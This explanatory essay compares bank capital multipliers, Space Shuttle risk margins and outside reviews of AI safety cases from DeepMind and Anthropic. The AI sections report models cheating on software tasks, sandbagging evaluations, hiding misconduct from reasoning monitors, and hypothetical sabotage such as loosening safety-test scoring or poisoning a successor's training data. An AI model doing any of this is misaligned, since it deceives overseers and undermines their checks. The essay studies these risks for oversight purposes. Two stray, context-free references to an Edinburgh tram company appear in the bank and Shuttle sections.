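A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose money whenever prices move. Regulators therefore make it hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. To decide how much, they need an estimate of how large the losses could be, usually value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is £10 million, it expects to lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not indicate how much more.

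In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators from large economies, agreed to let banks calculate their capital from their own VaR models instead of a standard formula. Under the rule in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank estimates its 99% VaR over ten trading days and holds

capital = the larger of (yesterday's VaR) and (*m* × average VaR over the past 60 business days)

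where *m* is at least three. American regulators made the rule compulsory from January 1998 for banks with significant trading risks, according to the Federal Register (1996).

Many banks thought the multiplier was too high. Some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all, and others said that tripling the result would remove the incentive to use a model. The Basel Committee replied that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily estimate into a cushion for losses that build up over a long bad period. It also noted that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistics imply, and that past prices can be a poor guide to future ones. It added that models miss trading within the day, cannot capture exceptional events, and simplify how they value complex products such as options.

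The committee judged a multiplier of three to be "appropriate and reasonable" but did not derive the number from these weaknesses. Later that year it tested the rule on the actual portfolios of several major banks. Even when tripled, the models' estimates generally led to lower capital requirements than the standard formula did (Basel Committee, 1996), so banks still had a reason to build the models.

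The regulators set a separate factor for one weakness in banks' models. A share or bond can lose value because of trouble at the company that issued it, and many models ignored sudden events such as a default. The Basel Committee's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* applied a factor of four to this part of the estimate until a bank could demonstrate that its model captured such events, and a factor of three after that. Edinburgh's tram company, by contrast, had its uplift reduced on the basis of work it had only planned.

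### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

The multiplier rises if a bank's estimates turn out too low. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) has each bank count its exceptions, the days when its actual loss exceeded its one-day VaR, over the past 250 trading days (about a year) and update the count every quarter. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions a year.

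The table gives the addition for each number of exceptions. The last two columns show how often an accurate model would produce that number by chance, and how often a model that covers only 97% of days would.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition | Multiplier | Accurate model (99%) | Inaccurate model (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
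| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR averages £10 million. A common shortcut converts this to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives £31.6 million. With four or fewer exceptions (days when losses exceeded the one-day VaR), the bank must hold three times the ten-day figure, or £95 million. With seven exceptions, the multiplier rises to 3.65 and the capital to £115 million. With ten, the bank must hold £126 million.

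Even 250 results a year can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. The 97% model goes unpenalised about one year in eight, and a model that covers 98% of days goes unpenalised 44% of the time. A stricter threshold would penalise more bad models but also more good ones. The Basel Committee therefore left a middle (yellow) zone where supervisors can use judgement. In that zone the multiplier normally rises unless the bank proves that its model is sound, for example by showing that an unusual burst of market volatility caused the exceptions. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

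The count does not reflect the size of a loss. Risk.net's *VAR breaches trip up Citi, CS USA and two others in Q3* reports that Credit Suisse's American business lost more than three times its VaR in one day that quarter, which counted as a single exception. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should be more concerned about large breaches, but the table includes no numerical adjustment for size.

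The committee chose the additions to bring a weak model back up to the 99% standard, so they roughly cancel the gain from a low estimate without penalizing the bank further. If a bank's results follow the normal distribution, a VaR that covers only 97% of days is about 19% too low. The bank should then expect seven or eight exceptions and a multiplier of about 3.7, so it would hold almost exactly the same capital as if it had reported an accurate VaR with a multiplier of three.

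A bank that understates its risk by more than this needs less capital than an honest bank. If it reported half of its true VaR, it would have about 30 exceptions a year, but the multiplier cannot rise above four. The bank would therefore hold only twice its true VaR, a third less than an honest bank. The deterrent is the supervisor's power to investigate and, in serious cases, to forbid the use of the model.

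### Cautious in calm years, too low in the crisis

For the first decade, banks mostly overstated their risk. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001), the first detailed study of models in actual use, found that large American banks overstated their VaR. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Losses were expected to exceed VaR on 74 of those days but did so on only two. The banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

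Some of this was caution, and some came from adding up the risks of different departments as if they would all lose money at the same time. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that another cause was supervisors penalising estimates that are too low but not ones that are too high. This can only be part of the explanation, because every extra pound of VaR requires a bank to hold at least three more pounds of capital.

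Many banks also compared VaR with daily profits that included fees and commissions, which made their models look more accurate. VaR covers only losses from price changes, and the extra income hid some of those losses. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that the practice could let a bad model pass and significantly reduce the capital a bank had to hold. The rule had defined the VaR estimate carefully but gave banks too much freedom in choosing which profits to test it against. American regulators banned the practice from 2013.

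*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used confidential daily data from five large American banks to assess their VaR before and after the financial crisis began. Before June 2007, the banks' VaR was roughly twice what their results justified, and they had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR). After that date, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The worst bank therefore had about 25 exceptions a year, ten times the intended number.

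The models reacted too slowly because they estimated future price moves from one to five years of past data. The calm years before the crisis kept the estimates low for months after markets became volatile. A simple statistical model that gave more weight to recent results would have done better, although it too had more exceptions than it should have.

A fixed multiplier carries these errors into the capital requirement, so banks had a larger cushion before the crisis than during it, when they needed it more. Before the crisis, tripling a VaR that was twice the correct figure gave about six times that figure. During the crisis, VaR at the two weakest banks averaged no more than 30% of the correct figure, and the maximum multiplier of four would have raised it to at most 1.2 times that figure.

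### Did banks understate their risk on purpose?

A model can be slow through honest error, but *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) also found signs of strategic misrepresentation. It uses quarterly figures from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should have produced 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

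The researchers then tested whether banks short of capital went on to have more exceptions. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. The link was stronger at banks with large trading businesses or poor recent share performance, and when the financial system was under stress.

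Alternatively, banks that ran short of capital may simply have had worse models. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone has less reason to avoid another, because it already faces extra scrutiny. Banks just above the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five exceptions probably has a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

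These results are consistent with the earlier overstatement of risk. A bank with plenty of capital can afford a cautious estimate, which keeps supervisors away. A bank that is short of capital saves money immediately by reporting less risk, and any penalty comes later, when raising capital may be cheaper. Backtesting therefore gives banks the weakest incentive to report honestly when they are short of capital, which is when a false estimate is most dangerous.

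### Stress periods, a smaller multiplier and a floor

The Basel Committee acknowledged in 2009 that most banks' trading losses during the crisis were well above the minimum capital requirement. It kept the multiplier but made banks calculate a second VaR, based on a year of heavy losses, and hold capital against both. This stopped a run of calm years from shrinking the whole requirement. The Committee expected the full set of changes to raise average capital for trading to two to three times its previous level.

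In 2016 the committee agreed to replace VaR with expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Suppose two banks both have a VaR of £10 million, but on their worst days one loses £11 million and the other £50 million. The second bank has a much higher expected shortfall, even though its VaR is the same. The new rule also bases the estimate on a period of market stress. With this stricter measure, the committee halved the minimum multiplier to 1.5, plus up to 0.5 for poor backtesting results. The smaller multiplier doesn't necessarily make the rule more lenient, because it applies to a larger estimate.

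Breaches of an ordinary VaR still determine this addition. Expected shortfall captures more of the danger than VaR, but it is harder to check against a year of results because, as O'Brien and Szerszen note, it takes more data to estimate with the same accuracy.

The committee also limited how much any bank could reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the 1996 rules, a modelled charge for risks specific to one company could not fall below 50% of the standard charge. In 2017 the committee agreed on a much broader floor. Regulators work out a bank's minimum capital from its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. Under the floor, a bank that uses its own models must report a total of at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to use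 £72.5 billion. Countries have been slow to bring the floor and the new trading rules into force.

A bank can offset a multiplier by lowering its risk estimate, but it can't offset a floor that way because the floor is calculated with a standard formula instead of the bank's own models. But a bank with unusually safe investments must then hold capital as if they were riskier. If the floor applies only to the total, a bank that is well above it because of its loans could still understate its trading risk. A floor also requires someone to write a credible standard formula first.

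Backtesting and the floor both rely on frequent, measurable results. But the backtest checks only whether a bank correctly predicts its losses on ordinary bad days. Regulators want to know about the far rarer losses that could ruin the bank, and they use the multiplier to allow for the difference between ordinary and ruinous losses.

### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's record is much shorter. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the first accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' odds, NASA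 could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The gap also appeared in estimates for the main engines. Managers put the chance of an engine-caused failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer at 1 or 2 in 100.

If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39%. The record is therefore long enough to reject the managers' estimate but too short to establish an exact figure, since two losses would also be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 50 per flight.

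Other analysts made estimates too, which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected:

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants' engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants who made more use of past data | about 1 in 35 |
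| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk model, covering part of the Shuttle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full risk models made after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Past failures were a better guide to risk than judgement. According to Feynman, the range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials dismissed such figures because they came from rockets without crews.

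Near the end of the programme, NASA applied its latest risk model to earlier flights and estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. Orr (2015) notes that the risk had fallen to 1 in 90 by one of the last flights. So the engineers had probably been too optimistic as well, though their estimates were far closer than their managers'.

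These retrospective figures are themselves estimates, made by people who knew how both accidents had happened. At odds of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had only about a 12% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as it did. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may have made the early flights look somewhat more dangerous than they were.

### How a safety margin disappeared

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three" for the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had been wearing away the rings, and on one flight the damage went a third of the way into a ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring would fail only if the cut was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to wear away at all. A bridge designed to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam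 cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

NASA also gradually removed a real margin on the engines, though each step had an explanation, as did each cut to the tram company's allowance. It originally allowed a part to operate for half as long as two samples had run without failing. For certain turbine blades, the limit eventually became 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Officials then argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke.

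### A margin for risks nobody has counted

A formal risk assessment adds up the chances of the accidents that analysts have thought of. The total will be too low if they missed some (unknown risks) or underestimated the chances of others (underappreciated risks). Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that the rubber O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft.

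NASA already made its projects keep margins on cost, schedule and weight, but not on the calculated chance of an accident. In 2014 its safety advisory panel called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the most that NASA would accept. Benjamin and colleagues proposed a way to set one:

total risk = known risk × (1 + *M*)

The margin ratio, *M*, is the uncounted risk divided by the known risk. Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a first flight. If *M* is 4, the total risk is five times the known risk, so the project must show that the known risk is no more than 1 in 500.

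| Margin ratio | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | The Shuttle and three families of rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Proven technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta, an American rocket based on an earlier one |
| About 2 | Mixed conditions, such as new technology and a tight schedule but safety ahead of cost | Atlas, an American rocket of the early Cold War |
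| About 4 | New technology, a tight schedule, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Technology far beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

The Shuttle figure compares two versions of NASA's retrospective model, one with the lessons of the accidents and one without. The full risk was about five times what a thorough assessment would have found before the 25th flight, and about three times what one would have found before the 87th.

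Across 15 rocket families, 21 of the first 75 launches (28%) failed, against a long-run failure rate of about 7%. This is weaker evidence, because most of those programmes never made a formal risk assessment, so the data measure how much more often new rockets fail than mature ones but not how far anyone had underestimated the risk.

Nuclear power is a better test. A 1975 American study predicted one accident with a melted reactor core for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents (counting Fukushima as one), about four times the predicted rate. Two happened in the first 4,000 or so years of operation, about ten times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been correct, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by the end of 2012.

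Encouragingly, these very different industries point to total risks between three and ten times the calculated risk. But each row of the table depends heavily on one or two programmes, and for Delta the researchers chose a ratio of 1 although their analysis found almost no uncounted risk. They present the ratios as typical values for guidance, to be replaced when better data exist. The ratios also assume a full assessment of the known risks, so they can't make up for an assessment that omits an important danger or covers only part of the spacecraft.

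### How the margin shrinks with experience

In all the programmes Benjamin and colleagues examined, total risk roughly halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each problem once it appeared. Under their table, a project can drop the margin after 125 flights if the risk has clearly levelled off.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, the NASA analysis behind the retrospective figures, found that the risk fell in steps after accidents rather than smoothly, and barely changed over the first 25 flights. Halving every 40 flights would have cut the risk by about a third in that time. Successful flights had taught NASA little about the main dangers, so under a rule that reduced the margin for each safe flight, NASA would have received credit for luck.

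Risk can also go up. In the late 1990s NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a ban on a chemical, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Foam destroyed Columbia on the Shuttle's 113th flight, twelve flights before the programme could have claimed a margin of zero. The condition that the system be "the same or equivalent" therefore matters as much as the number of flights. A regulator would have to decide which changes reset the count. AI developers change their systems far more often than NASA did, and they have no comparable record of outcomes.

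### What the spaceflight margin rewards

The margin encourages a project to use proven technology, test it thoroughly and leave enough time, since all three can lower the ratio. But it also gives a team under pressure more reason to leave out a risk. With a ratio of 4, an extra reported risk of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1 in 200 against NASA's limit on acceptable risk, so the team gains five times as much by omitting it as it would without the margin.

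Benjamin and colleagues multiply the known risk, instead of adding a fixed amount, because a repair often prevents other kinds of accident besides the one that prompted it. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began to inspect the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and these inspections also helped them find damage from tiny meteoroids. But Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow repair has no such benefit. If a team halves the known risk by fixing one valve, the formula also halves the allowance for unknown risks, although those risks have not changed.

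To choose the right row, and so the right ratio, a project would have to admit that its schedule was too tight or that its managers put cost ahead of safety. Few managers would write that down, so an outsider would have to judge whether it was true. A project also has nothing like the bank's daily results to show that its ratio was too low, unless it loses a spacecraft.

Multiplying the 1986 shuttle estimates by 5 would have raised the engineers' figure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, fairly close to the retrospective estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. It would have raised the managers' figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is still more than 1,600 times too low, and no plausible factor could have corrected it. A reviewer could have found the problem before the accident by asking engineers and managers separately for their figures, as Feynman did afterwards.

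## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports serious gaps in a paper that Google DeepMind had put online. The reviewers worked mostly from that paper and, unlike Feynman, who could question NASA's managers and engineers, could not question the company's staff directly.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

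Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics accused it of breaking public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). In May, Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It is hard to prove that a model has no such aims. They argued instead that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had them. The argument has two steps:

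1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (getting around oversight as well as the most skilled people could) and at least basic situational awareness (working out and using the relevant details of its own deployment).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

For the first step, DeepMind compared the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to sabotage one.

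For the second step, DeepMind relied on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules, as long as a monitoring system doesn't catch it. In one awareness test, a settings file limits the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

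DeepMind's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results of 50 attempts at each test. The model failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness tests. It did better at stealth, roughly matching humans on two of the five tests, with success rates of about 44% and 35%. Those two scores do not undermine the argument, because the second step requires only that the model lack one of the abilities.

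### Did the safety case inform a release?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or had meant it only as research. DeepMind cited it in the model's documentation but later described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reused the tests and stated that the company had no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on them. DeepMind still relied on the safety case's argument after outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It responded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and awareness.

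Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now requires a safety case only when a model reaches a "critical" level of ability, at which it could pose a risk of severe harm. The company has moved stealth and awareness to a lower "tracked" level, for harm that is significant but not severe, although the definition is almost the same as the one for a critical level in 2025. A model that reaches the tracked level gets a risk assessment but no safety case, unless it also reaches a critical level for something else. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, criticises the new level as vague and notes that the company does not specify when outside experts will take part. A regulator that wanted outsiders to review a safety case about scheming would have to require one itself.

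### Four person-months of work

Stephen Barrett led the review, as well as the 2025 work on confidence in safety cases. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had less contact with DeepMind than the evaluator METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

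The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion. They judged the case using Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. Some of their objections are about that method's rules for laying out an argument, but the most important ones do not depend on the method.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. To examine its scope, they then asked what DeepMind was claiming, about which system, where and for how long. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper had left the threshold for society to decide. Nobody can test a claim about a harm of unknown size, so the reviewers defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

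DeepMind had also not described the deployed system. The reviewers listed eleven components themselves, including the model's memory, its tools, the monitoring software and the people who approve its work. They wrote that DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. This criticism is a little unfair, because DeepMind ran the model as an agent, with software that prompted it to plan and reflect. But a test setup still differs from a working system with real permissions and months of stored information.

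The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities relevant to the case, because a model that understands its surroundings and plans well is a better product. They wanted DeepMind to state what evidence would show that the case no longer held.

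### Does severe harm require stealth?

Next, the reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm. In one, a model helps to write the software for safety tests and slightly loosens the scoring, so that a more dangerous successor passes months later. In another, which involves no scheming, an engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems, the agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the changes without noticing that they could bring down Google's cloud service. The agent could cause such a failure without stealth or awareness, though they might help.

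DeepMind's top claim covers any severe harm, which weakens the possible reply that its argument was only about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim that broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

The reviewers used these routes to judge how strict to be, a step they call criticality. They considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed, and whether anyone could control it once it began. They concluded that the case needed very strong evidence. A similar combination of these factors in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest safety requirements.

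The reviewers then looked for evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a premise DeepMind needed for its comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, and they also found counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

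The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike incident qualifies. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. But if a disastrous change can get past a company's checks by accident, a saboteur might get a similar one through without exceptional stealth. The saboteur would still need the skill to know which change would do the damage, which is different from the skill DeepMind tested.

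### What the tests support

Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), then criticised each other's work. They listed 20, and DeepMind had already pointed out half of them, including that a model might act too fast for people to oversee and that DeepMind had compared the model with very few humans. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the risk these doubts left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

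Sandbagging is an especially difficult defeater here, because a model with the abilities in question would be able to fail the tests deliberately and would have a reason to do so. DeepMind acknowledged the problem but took no steps to rule it out. By October 2026 it was giving the subject more attention. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

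To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

They expressed the answers in words:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on these tests | Moderate |
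| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| It lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

DeepMind's claim has weaker support when it is extended from the tests to the real world. A model might fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools, or it might gain awareness gradually from stored notes and earlier sessions, which the tests mostly left out. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim much support. One required the model to cover up traces of its own misconduct, and the other required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it.

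The reviewers declined to put numbers on any of this because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also thought the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities, which more precise arithmetic couldn't settle.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without an ability fails a test 90% of the time and a model with it fails 30% of the time. One failure triples the odds that the model lacks the ability, and eleven independent failures multiply them by about 177,000. But nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model realises that it has to change a settings file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests, and three failures would multiply the odds by only 27. In this example, the judgement about overlap changes the result more than 6,000-fold, far more than any adjustment factor a regulator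 is likely to choose.

### The case against the case

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. In the first, they argued that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of around one in a billion, which is often required in industries where failures can kill many people, just by testing a system whose inner workings are opaque. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a test, its true success rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a success.

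The second counter-case was against DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, because people get tired, trust software too readily and can't read everything an AI system produces. The third was that product tests are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind the product, such as who can veto a release and how the company checks each new version.

The reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind reported in *Gemini 2.5* that outside testers had tried an early version and judged that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. The reviewers held the paper to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research.

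The reviewers also gave DeepMind credit for publishing the safety case and releasing its tests, and called the case unusually explicit about its reasoning and weak points. They worried that criticism might discourage other developers from publishing. Requiring publication would remove that problem, because the most open company would no longer be the only one exposed to criticism.

### A document without the work behind it

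Many of these gaps are common in AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that such cases start too late and omit much of the work that a safety case is supposed to summarise. In older industries, engineers list the hazards, try to remove each one, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

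Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the method's use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record justifies trusting the method only if developers also adopt the practices behind it. They found that a published template for a cyber safety case attached evidence directly to a claim, without an argument explaining why the evidence supported it. Barrett's team found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

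Their appeal to established practice would be stronger if there were better evidence that safety cases make systems safer, but Buhl and colleagues found little. The two groups of critics also disagree about whether a safety case must quantify risk. Barrett's team wants developers to set a maximum tolerable chance of harm and show that the remaining risk falls below it. Feakins and colleagues accept arguments without numbers and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. If they are right, a regulator may often have no credible base estimate to adjust.

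### A factor cannot repair a broken step

DeepMind's safety case contained no estimate of risk, so a regulator would have had no number to multiply by an adjustment factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind had put the chance that the model had enough stealth at 1%, the chance that it had enough awareness at 1%, and the chance of severe harm if it had both at 10%. If the two abilities are independent, the risk is 1 in 100,000. A tenfold adjustment factor raises it to 1 in 10,000.

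If the reviewers are right that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, and the other numbers stay the same, the first 1% no longer applies and the risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the adjusted figure. If an engineer also gives the model all the information it needs, the 1% for awareness no longer applies either, and the risk is 1 in 10. A regulator could not have chosen the right factor in advance, because its size depends on which step is wrong. Once a reviewer has found the error, it makes more sense to correct the argument than to multiply its result by a factor.

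The reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. Norway's reviewers already do this when a ministry gives them inadequate papers. An AI regulator could do the same, and apply its adjustment factor only after the developer had fixed the argument and produced a new estimate.

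## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The evaluator METR has reviewed several of them, so its reviews show which faults Anthropic fixed and which came back in later reports. Anthropic has given its outside reviewers unredacted drafts and answered their questions, whereas Barrett's team had to judge DeepMind's safety case mostly from a published paper.

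### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, to be "very low but not negligible". It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

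METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic supplied the unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it and samples of test data. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but managed only one interview. It had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

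The checklist still exposed a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. Training that penalises a model for writing about misconduct may teach it to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but still commit it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. An outsider with only the published document could not have discovered the mistake.

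METR's main disagreement concerned the same weakness. Anthropic's tests could miss a model that acts on a bad aim out of something like instinct, without writing down a plan. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, so readers saw Anthropic's argument only after METR had helped fix it.

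### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made the same claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the company again supplied an unredacted draft and an internal critique, and it answered more than two dozen questions. The public version left out five passages, none of which influenced METR's conclusions much.

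METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise. The tests had also missed bad behaviour that METR knew of. On one set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs, probably over twice the rate of the previous model, though METR did not consider the comparison rigorous. The second objection was that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

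Access to private information sometimes made METR more doubtful. Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert misbehaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This slightly eased METR's concern about the result, but also made it a little more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. After Anthropic revised its report in early March, METR updated its review, which then had two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. Both versions were published, and METR advised readers to use the first. Publishing both improved on the pilot, because a regulator who sees only the corrected argument can't tell how much the developer relied on the reviewer to find its mistakes.

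### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

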